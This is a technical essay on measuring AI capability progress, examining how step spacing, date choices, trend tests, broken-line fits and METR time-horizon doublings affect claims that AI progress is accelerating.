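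Computing power is the other candidate for the unit. One could define a step in capability as the gain from training a model with, say, ten times as much computing power and the same software. By combining capability scores with estimates of training compute, Epoch AI found that each year developers need about a sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability, which is equivalent to software efficiency doubling every 4.6 months. The unit is physical and would suit a study of the research loop, but the estimates of training compute it requires are becoming scarce. Epoch AI's July table has only a "speculative" estimate for GPT-5 and none for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5.

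The delay between two models reaching the same score doesn't depend on how the index is spaced. For example, OpenAI's o3 passed 145 points in April 2025, and 204 days later Kimi K2 Thinking became the first model with openly available weights to do so. But a claim of acceleration involves comparing different levels, so it always depends on the spacing.

### A ladder of five-point steps

The September table from Epoch AI gives these dates for steps at 125, 130 and so on.

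| Step | First model to reach it | Score | Released | Days since last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 20 June 2024 | 464 |
| 135 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| 140 | o1 | 142.67 | 17 December 2024 | 96 |
| 145 | o3 | 147.06 | 16 April 2025 | 120 |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
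| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 23 April 2026 | 133 |
| 165 | None by 1 September 2026 | – | – | At least 131 |

The last interval ended with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September. Epoch AI has since given it a score of 167, so the wait for 165 was between 131 and 133 days.

These dates look like a one-off rise in pace, with no sign of continuing acceleration. The first interval is more than a year, the next is under three months, and after that the intervals get slightly longer. However, the only evidence for the initial drop is a single long interval, and the result depends a surprising amount on where the ladder starts.

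If the steps are placed every 5 points from 127 to 162, the first date is 9 April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo reached 127. The intervals after that are 156, 96, 0, 120, 216, 107 and 96 days. The long first interval disappears because most of GPT-4's year in the lead falls before the first step. The interval of zero days occurs because o1 was the first model to pass both 137 and 142. The 216 days run from o3, which passed 147 by 0.06 points, to Gemini 3 Pro, the first model above 152.

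One could report either a dramatic acceleration or a slowdown from this ladder. The last three intervals alone suggest an acceleration, falling from 216 days to 96, but their average is 140 days, compared with 93 for the first four, which suggests a slowdown. Both reports would use the same models, scores and release dates as the ladder that starts at 125.

The two ladders give nearly the same average time per five-point step, 113 days from 127 to 162 and 112 days from 130 to 160. The order of long and short intervals is unreliable because new models often beat the record by several points at once, and those jumps are not small compared with a five-point step. Larger steps don't help much. Ten-point steps starting at 130 give intervals of 180, 233 and 259 days, while those starting at 127 give 252, 120 and 323 days.

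The ladder that starts at 125 has its own weakness, because two of its steps, 130 and 150, are exactly the scores that Epoch AI assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those models therefore reach their steps by definition. If every step were 0.01 points higher, both models would miss theirs, and the intervals up to 160 would be 548, 0, 96, 120, 174, 65 and 133 days.

### Choosing a date

Several dates could count as the day a model reached a step. Companies finish training it, announce it, give it to a few customers and then sell it to everyone, and these events can be months apart.

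Epoch AI's July table lists separate publication and release dates, which for o3 are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. With the publication date, the 145 step comes only three days after the 140 step, and the next step takes another 230 days. The release date is the better choice here because Epoch AI scored the April version, and applying that score to December assumes that OpenAI changed nothing in between.

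The end of training is closer to what a study of AI research needs, since that is when the developers had made the model. But companies rarely publish the date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a page from a company that compares models, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. Training must therefore have ended between then and the model's release in September. That window of about five months is longer than any recent interval on the ladder that starts at 125.

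Fortunately, a delay between training and release does no harm if it stays the same. The relation is

release interval = training interval + change in delay

If every company always took four months to test a finished model, every release date would be four months late, but the intervals between releases would still be correct. If the delay instead fell steadily from 180 days to 60 over six steps, each interval would be 20 days too short, and someone might mistake shorter testing for faster research.

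Whether to count models that only their makers can use depends on the effect being studied. Public releases matter for public effects such as competition or misuse, but internal models matter more for the research feedback loop, because a company's researchers can use a model long before its customers can. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a team of Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, a task that had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. Anthropic includes unreleased models in its version of the index, the AECI, but outsiders have to work mostly with public ones. A series should use one kind or the other throughout, since switching from public to internal models partway would shorten one interval by the full delay between internal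 use and public release.

One underlying model can also have both a public and a restricted version. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, but an earlier Opus model answers high-risk requests about cybersecurity or biology. A tester who ran such questions on Fable 5.2 would partly be measuring the older model. The record of a milestone should therefore include the version tested as well as the date.

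The next choice is between first crossing and interpolation. First crossing dates a step to the release of the first model that scores at or above it, as in the table. Interpolation draws a straight line between consecutive record-setters and uses the day the line reaches the step. For example, o1-mini scored 136.64 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.67 in December, so the line between them reaches 140 in early November. The table below shows how much this and the other choices matter.

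| Days between steps | 125–130 | 130–135 | 135–140 | 140–145 | 145–150 | 150–155 | 155–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing, September scores | 464 | 84 | 96 | 120 | 113 | 126 | 133 |
| With July's score for GPT-5.2 Pro | 464 | 84 | 96 | 120 | 113 | 182 | 77 |
| With o3 dated to December 2024 | 464 | 84 | 96 | 3 | 230 | 126 | 133 |
| With steps 0.01 points higher | 548 | 0 | 96 | 120 | 174 | 65 | 133 |
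| Interpolated | – | 63 | 74 | 149 | 127 | 125 | 107 |

The last four intervals drift upwards from 120 days to 133 under first crossing but fall from 149 to 107 under interpolation, so the choice of rule is enough to reverse the apparent trend. The row with July's score is also misleading. It ends with a drop from 182 days to 77, which could have looked in July like a sudden doubling of the pace, but the drop had disappeared by September.

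First crossing can date a step late by as much as the gap between two records, but its date is the day a model at that level became available. Interpolation smooths out the jumps but assigns dates on which no such model was available. It also can't date a step until after a model has passed it, and it can't date the 125 step at all because the table has no earlier record to draw a line from. Interpolation is usually better for measuring pace, while first crossing is better for a rule that triggers an action on a known day.

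For a step that no model has reached yet, the right entry is a minimum interval, such as "at least 131 days" for the 165 step on 1 September. Leaving out the unfinished interval makes progress look faster than it is, because long intervals are more likely than short ones to be unfinished on the day of the analysis. Treating the minimum as the final length is also a mistake, because an interval that began last week may last longer than a week.

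### Pauses and withheld models

Safety decisions have recently added to the delays. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it again halted training of its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

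Holding back a finished model and stopping training both lengthen an interval, but they affect later intervals differently. Suppose a company finishes training a model every 120 days, releases each one 60 days later, and each reaches the next step. Then one of two things interrupts it:

| Case | Release intervals (days) |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 120, 120, 120, 120 |
| Company holds one finished model back for 40 days | 120, 120, 160, 80 |
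| Company stops training for 40 days | 120, 120, 160, 120 |
| Company never releases one model | 120, 120, 240, 0 |

When the company delays the release of a finished model, the next interval is too short. Someone who started counting after the delay would see the interval fall from 160 days to 80 and might call it an acceleration, although the researchers worked at the same speed throughout. If the company never releases the model, its successor reaches two steps on the same day.

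A pause in training delays the next model, so the interval really is longer. But the extra time reflects a decision to stop, and it provides little evidence of how quickly the researchers make progress when they are allowed to work. They may also use the pause to plan experiments or improve the software, in which case the next model could make up for some of the lost time.

If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed GPT-6 Astra day for day, it accounts for 14 of the 131 to 133 days between the steps at 160 and 165. But the pause may have delayed the model by less, or mainly affected its successors, so it would be a mistake to subtract every pause from the intervals automatically. It is better to report the interval unadjusted and add a second figure of about 118 days, the lowest that the pause could justify.

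GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to account for because it has no public score. If it would have reached 170, its cancellation removed a milestone that the public record would have dated to October. OpenAI's researchers may still have learned from Astra how to build the next model. An internal series could include the withheld model, but anyone compiling a public series should leave the date blank and mark the open interval as affected.

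### The models of autumn 2026

After GPT-6 Astra, the next step on the ladder that starts at 125 is 170. The trend line in Epoch AI's September table, which uses only models up to June, reaches 170 on about 2 January 2027. That would make the interval about 121 days, similar to the previous ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 could have brought the date forward. On 12 November, three days after its release, the trend line was at 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model, so a score of 167 or 170 would be unremarkable. Anthropic's own account doesn't narrow the range much. Mediasat reports that the new models beat Opus 5.5, released in September, on nearly every test Anthropic ran. However, Mythos 5.2 was roughly on a par with Opus 5.5 on most of Anthropic's evaluations for finding software vulnerabilities.

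If Fable 5.2 scores at least 170 and no model before it did, the latest interval is 67 days, the shortest on the ladder and about half as long as the one before. If it scores exactly 170, interpolation would instead give about 105 days for the step from 165 to 170, because GPT-6 Astra was already two points past 165 when it came out. If it scores 169.9, the interval has not ended yet.

On the ladder that starts at 127, GPT-6 Astra may not have reached the 167 step, because its published score of 167 is rounded. If its exact score is at least 167.0, the intervals since o3 are 216, 107, 96 and 86 days, each shorter than the last. If its exact score is slightly lower, such as 166.9, the fourth interval is longer than 86 days and lasts until a later model reaches 167.

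## Testing whether the intervals keep getting shorter

A series of capability milestones gives only a few intervals, and some will be shorter than others by chance. A trend test measures how often chance alone would produce intervals that shrink as consistently as the observed ones.

### Counting pairs of intervals

The Mann-Kendall test, one of the simplest trend tests, uses only the order of the intervals. The ladder that starts at 125 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using July's score for GPT-5.2 Pro, gives eight intervals: 464, 84, 96, 120, 113, 182, 77 and 131 days. The last interval may be two days longer, but that would not change the result.

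The test compares each interval with every later one. A pair scores +1 if the later interval is longer, −1 if it is shorter and 0 if the two are equal. In symbols,

S = sum of sgn(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all pairs in which j comes after i

where sgn gives the sign of the difference. Eight intervals make 28 pairs, so S would be −28 if every interval were shorter than all those before it.

| Interval (days) | Later ones longer | Later ones shorter | Net |
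|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| 84 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 96 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 120 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 113 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 182 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 77 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 0 |

S is 0. Half of the falling pairs come from the long first interval, and without it, S for the other seven is +7. The intervals got shorter after the first one but showed no further tendency to shorten.

PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US government laboratory, recommends an exact probability table for ten or fewer values. The table is made by counting the possible orders of the values. Eight different values have 40,320 possible orders. At least 22 of the 28 pairs fall (S ≤ −16) in 1,230 of those orders, or about 3%, and at least 21 fall (S ≤ −14) in slightly more than 5%. At the usual 5% threshold, an analyst therefore needs at least 22 falling pairs to call the decline a trend.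 With four intervals, only a perfect decline passes, because it has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring by luck. Three intervals are too few for even a perfect decline to pass.

Statistics How To's *Mann Kendall Trend Test* recommends at least eight to ten measurements, because with fewer the test will probably miss a real trend. Even with eight, it can miss a mild one. Recent intervals on this ladder vary by about 30% around their typical length. With that much variation, if the underlying trend made each interval 10% shorter than the one before, halving them about every seven steps, S would by a rough calculation reach −16 only about half the time. If the trend made each interval 25% shorter, S would almost always reach −16. The result of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a steep acceleration continuing over the whole series, but much weaker evidence against a mild one. PNNL describes a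 more exact way to find the odds, which is to generate 1,000 artificial series with a chosen trend and amount of noise, run the test on each and count how often it finds the trend.

The count also ignores the size of each difference. As *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* (2021) points out, a pair contributes +1 or −1 however large the difference is. The fall from 464 days to 84 therefore counts the same as the fall from 120 to 113, and S would still be 0 if the first interval had been 183 days. The paper proposes counting only meaningful differences. Here, ignoring differences of less than two weeks removes two rises and two falls, so S stays at 0.

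A bigger problem is that S can't distinguish a one-off rise in pace from a continuing acceleration, so a significant result may show only that interval length dropped once, near the middle of the series. If four intervals of roughly twelve months are followed by four of roughly six, the later interval is shorter in all 16 pairs that straddle the drop. S is then −16 if the other pairs balance out, and the series passes the test even though the intervals aren't shrinking within either half. If the same drop comes after the first interval, only seven pairs straddle it and S is about −7, well short of the threshold.

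The test also assumes independent measurements, but neighbouring intervals share a date. A late release lengthens one interval and shortens the next, so the probabilities in the table are approximate.

Small changes in the data can produce what looks like a strong trend in either direction. With the September scores, the intervals of 182 and 77 days become 126 and 133. S is then +10 for all eight intervals and +17 for the last seven. Only 27 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven intervals give an S that high, so an analyst could report a statistically significant slowdown. But raising every step by 0.01 points cuts the +17 to +9, and about one order in eight gives an S at least that high.

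On the ladder that starts at 127, the last four intervals may be 216, 107, 96 and 86 days, depending on GPT-6 Astra's exact score. Each would then be shorter than the one before, which is just enough to pass the test. However, 216 days is the longest interval on that ladder, so any later interval had to be shorter. All eight intervals together have an S of only −7.

### Fitting a line with a break

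A list of intervals leaves out how much each model cleared its step by. GPT-5.2 Pro cleared its step by 0.07 points and o1 by 2.67, but the ladder records only that each had passed. Plotting each record-setting model's score against its release date uses all the scores, and the curve that best fits the points shows how the intervals are changing. A straight line means the intervals are constant, a line whose slope changes once means they changed once, and a curve that keeps steepening means they keep shrinking.

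A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, because it can also fit random variation. Two common scores, AIC and BIC, correct for this by adding a penalty for each number the analyst estimates. Lower scores are better, and BIC's penalty is usually larger.

Epoch AI used both scores to compare a straight line with a broken one. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 of them set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, Epoch AI fitted two lines that met at that date, and it kept the date that left the smallest errors. It then repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the answer varied.

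| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

At these paces, a five-point step takes 219 days before the break and 118 days after it. The broken line had a lower, and therefore better, AIC than the straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Its AIC was also lower in 90% of the resamplings, and its BIC in about 80%.

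Searching for the best date makes a break look more significant than it is. Suppose a test at a single date, picked in advance, gives a false break in 5% of steady series. If an analyst tried 20 dates and reported the best result, there would be at least one false break in 64% of steady series if the results were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Using the date of a famous event, such as the release of a well-known model, doesn't fix this if the analyst chose the event after looking at the graph.

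The remedy is to compare the best break in the real data with the best break the same search finds in steady data. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for a break at an unknown date among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

Searching for the break date also affects estimates of the pace after the break. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, tried a break at every model release with at least three models on each side. For one of its metrics, the compute multiplier, the best date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. *TasteVal* estimated the uncertainty in the metric's doubling time after the break by choosing the break date again in each random resample. Holding the date fixed narrowed the range to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but that range leaves out the uncertainty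 about when the break happened.

Epoch AI's resampling also gives a range for the date of the break, but its AIC and BIC scores count the date as one estimated parameter. That may be too small a penalty for a date chosen as the best of 5,000 candidates. If the date counted as three parameters, the broken line would still score better than an unbroken one on AIC, by about one point, but worse on BIC, by about two. A simulation could show how large the penalty should be by measuring how often the search finds an equally good break in steadily rising scores.

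The whole 90% interval for the break date falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Those models could still have caused the break, because Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet. If scores jumped in September, the second line would have to start before the jump to reach the higher level. This kind of fit can therefore put the break months too early.

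Epoch AI's analysis favours some speed-up over none. It doesn't show whether the pace rose once or was still rising, because Epoch AI left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 made that comparison, among others. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
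- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which steady doubling is a straight line
- an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions on several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways to check whether the result depended on the choice of models. One version used only record-setting models. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The other two turned the records into daily figures, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

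Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve, where *t* is time and the other letters are numbers to estimate from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one break | Straight line, or two joined lines | Changes once at most |
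| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The last five curves represent continuing acceleration. On the time-horizon measure, they are steeper than they look because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve there means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

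Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the data ran out. It measured errors at five distances into the future but chose six months as the main one beforehand, so that it could not pick the distance that gave the most striking result.

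There was strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. The reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, predicted best across the three. In this fit, performance jumped when reasoning models arrived, and their trend was then two to three times as steep as that of other models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

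The exception has two possible explanations. Developers had not aimed their recent training at WeirdML's unusually tight conditions, so the rate of progress there may really have stayed the same. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

The reasoning split did not clearly beat the other curves. Epoch AI removed observations one at a time (or, for daily data, a tenth of the series at a time) and noted every curve that beat the leading one in at least 5% of these trials. For each measure, several steepening curves met that threshold. Epoch AI describes the procedure as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

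Six months is too short to separate the two patterns. Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, and that pace either stays constant or grows by 20% a year. After six months, the two predictions differ by only 0.3 points. Record-setting reasoning models are about 0.9 points from their trend line on average, so a 0.3-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise. After two years, the predictions would be almost 6 points apart.

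The reasoning split may also have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI chose it in 2026, when reasoning models had already done well, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. Still, the split is based on how the models work and doesn't require searching through thousands of dates. That makes it a more believable description of past progress than a break found by trial, though it may not predict future progress any better.

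None of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves, which do level off, to METR's time horizons, with one component for base models and one for reasoning. The S-shape had by far the smallest errors of the three shapes tested, and it implied that capabilities would plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

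But the paper measured errors on the same AI models it had used to fit the curves. It also notes that the comparison isn't rigorous, because its own curve has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential. An S-curve is especially hard to judge this way because its early part looks like an exponential and its ceiling may lie far beyond the data. On the ECI, at least, the best score had not flattened by June 2026.

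### The pace since reasoning models

Epoch AI returned to the ECI in September 2026 with more data, fitting one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line 14, so a five-point gain takes about 304 days on the first and 130 days on the second. The lines overlap in time because Epoch AI counted some models as non-reasoning until February 2025. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

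This estimate differs from the earlier one of 8 and 15 points a year partly because the two lines don't have to meet, so some of the rise that counted as slope in the joined lines now counts as a jump between the separate ones. The 6-point line also starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the earlier analysis went back to 2021.

If scores have risen by a constant 14 points a year since September 2024, the pace increased only once. If the pace were still rising, the scores should tend to lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. PNNL's guide includes a check for such patterns, the runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of scores on the same side of the line. These stretches are called runs, and there are few of them when neighbouring scores cluster on one side. The scores of the 13 reasoning models form eight runs, and a random arrangement would average about seven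 and a half, so there is no sign of clustering.

In the best quadratic fit to the same 13 scores, the pace does rise, from about 12 points a year in September 2024 to about 16 in June 2026. But the curvature is only about as large as its standard error, so luck could easily produce it.

Adding GPT-6 Astra at its published 167 points strengthens the curvature to about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 2.2 for 14 models. Astra's score is also rounded and comes from a later edition of the index. The result is a hint of continuing acceleration that two or three more record-setting models could confirm or remove.

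The hint of acceleration is odd, because over the same period the intervals on the ladder that starts at 125 got longer, from 84 days to more than 130. The short early intervals came from o1-mini and o1, which each beat the previous record by about six points. The quadratic starts at o1-mini, after the first jump, and uses every later score instead of only the dates on which a model passed a step. The same public scores can therefore suggest a mild slowdown or a mild acceleration, and neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other.

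### How soon a sudden speed-up would show

Someone watching for a feedback loop wants to recognise an acceleration while it is under way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how quickly this is possible, using simulated data in which the true capability trend is known. In a typical run, 600 models appear at random times over ten years. Their capability rises steadily until the start of 2027, when the pace suddenly doubles. The 30 benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout, and each model is tested on a random quarter of them.

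The detection method uses only the benchmark scores. It estimates the models' capabilities as the ECI does, fits a line with one break to the estimates for the best models, and reports an acceleration if the line is sufficiently steeper after the break than before it. It also has to estimate the break date from the scores.

When the pace of every model doubled and the noise was moderate, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was not much quicker to detect. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

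Acceleration is easier to detect in the simulation than in reality for several reasons. In the illustrative settings, the random error in a model's capability typically equals less than two months of progress. The simulation has 60 models a year, all scattered around the same trend until the break, so 10 to 15 new ones arrive in the first two or three months after it. Real releases include many small or lagging models, and only seven set a record on the ECI in the ten months after GPT-5. Simulated scores are also available as soon as a model appears, while real testing may take weeks.

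The method's main weakness is false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested it on data with no acceleration, and it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The paper therefore recommends using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

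Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has really doubled, and that the method always raises such an alarm when it has. In 100 such situations, there would be 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the chance of a real doubling from 10% to about 23%, but it would still be much more likely to be false.

The method also nearly detected the real change in 2024. On Epoch AI's historical data, it found a break in April of that year, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just below the threshold of 2 needed to trigger an alarm. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the change but also produced more false alarms.

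A gradual acceleration would take much longer to notice than a sudden one. If a pace of 14 points a year suddenly doubled, the best score would be 3.5 points above the old trend line after three months. If the pace instead grew by 20% a year, it would take about 19 months to reach the same gap. The figure of two to three months applies only to a sudden change, but a feedback loop might start slowly.

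### A checklist for claims of acceleration

1. **Scale.** Find out what counts as an equal step, and whether the analyst fixed the steps before looking at the dates.
2. **Number of intervals.** Three falling intervals prove nothing, and eight can reveal only a fairly steep decline.
3. **The largest drop.** Look at the intervals after it. If they are level, the evidence favours a one-off rise in pace.
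4. **The break date.** If the analyst searched for it, the significance test should allow for the search.
5. **Rival curves.** A claim of continuing acceleration needs a steepening curve that predicts new scores better than a line with one break does.
6. **Small changes.** Shift the steps slightly, use another edition of the scores and remove one model. The conclusion should survive all three.
7. **False alarms.** Ask how often the same method would report an acceleration in data that rose steadily.

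## Timing the doublings in task length

Each doubling of METR's time horizon counts as a milestone, which gives a second series of dates on a scale that doesn't come from Epoch AI's index.

### From pass and fail to a horizon

METR's test has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For the rest, it relies on estimates. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but don't know the project beforehand. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project might be quicker.

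Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

This has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of *t*, the time a person needs, as the difficulty of the task. METR estimates the 50% time horizon *h* and the slope β separately for each model. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

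80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with an *h* of four hours and a β of 1 should pass 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. Real models can have much shallower curves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A model can reliably pass some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

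For any two models, the horizons and release dates give an implied doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

### Three windows on one series

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), an update published in January, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the doubling time over three periods, with a 95% interval for each.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
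|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 come from nested periods, so they are not independent evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Every model released since 2024 is in all three periods, and one unusually strong model at the end of 2025 would lower all three figures.

A single change of pace can produce the same pattern. Suppose that the time horizon doubled every 12 months until the end of 2023 and every 4 months in 2024 and 2025, with models spread evenly over the years. A straight line through the data since 2019 would give a doubling time of 8.6 months, compared with 4.8 months for the data since 2023 and 4 months for the data since 2024. The estimate falls twice, although the pace changed only once, because later starting points leave out more of the slow years.

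Comparing periods that don't overlap is more informative. By METR's January figures, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 4.1 doublings at 174 days each. It then grew to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 2.4 doublings at 113 days each. These figures support a rise in pace, but two periods are too few to tell whether the pace was still rising.

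The measured doubling time also depends on when the period starts. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version. Starting in 2024 leaves out those eight flat months and begins just before the rapid climb, which helps explain why the 89-day figure is so low.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 20% difference between the old and new doubling times came mainly from the change in the test.

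### One doubling at a time

In 2025 the implied doubling times got longer from one record-setting model to the next, going by the January figures:

| From | To | Horizon (minutes) | Days apart | Implied doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 60 to 121 | 51 | 50 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 121 to 214 | 113 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 to 320 | 109 | 188 |

The apparent sharp slowdown, in a year that supposedly showed an acceleration, is mostly noise. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Such intervals exaggerate the error in comparisons between models, because they allow for a completely new set of tasks, while all the models faced the same ones. But if GPT-5's true horizon were 170 minutes, which is well inside the interval, the last two doubling times would be about 230 and 119 days, and the slowdown would become a speed-up.

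Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of nearly 12 hours 73 days after Opus 4.5, which implies a doubling time of about two months. With Opus 4.6, the series has dates for horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, so the intervals between doublings can be counted directly. However, a difference of two minutes in o3's horizon would change these intervals.

| Step | Days if o3 scores 121 minutes | Days if o3 scores 119 minutes |
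|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 51 | 164 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 222 | 109 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 73 | 73 |

METR obtained two values for o3 on the new tasks, 121 minutes in its main results and 119 minutes in a comparison of two testing systems. The first value puts o3 just past the two-hour step. If the second is used instead, GPT-5 becomes the first model to pass, and the intervals between steps get steadily shorter, as if each doubling were speeding up the next.

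A line fitted to many models is less fragile than this. In its original paper, METR found that steady doubling fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, in which each doubling would come faster than the last. This is evidence against continuing acceleration up to March 2025, but most of the fast growth came later. Epoch AI compared eight curves using more recent horizons and found a speed-up, but could not determine its shape.

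METR's list of records is also incomplete. METR says it doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release, and in August 2026 its tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A missing model can make a step look later than it was.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

Counting doublings treats the step from 3 minutes to 6 as equal to the step from 3 hours to 6. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checks this by re-analysing the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimating how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten.

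The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the supposed acceleration began. Even a steady rise in capability would have produced several quick doublings there. The stretch can't explain all of the speed-up, because the doublings of 2025 came after it and still averaged 113 days, well under the long-run figure of 196. But it makes the figure for models since 2024 a poor guide to how fast later doublings should come.

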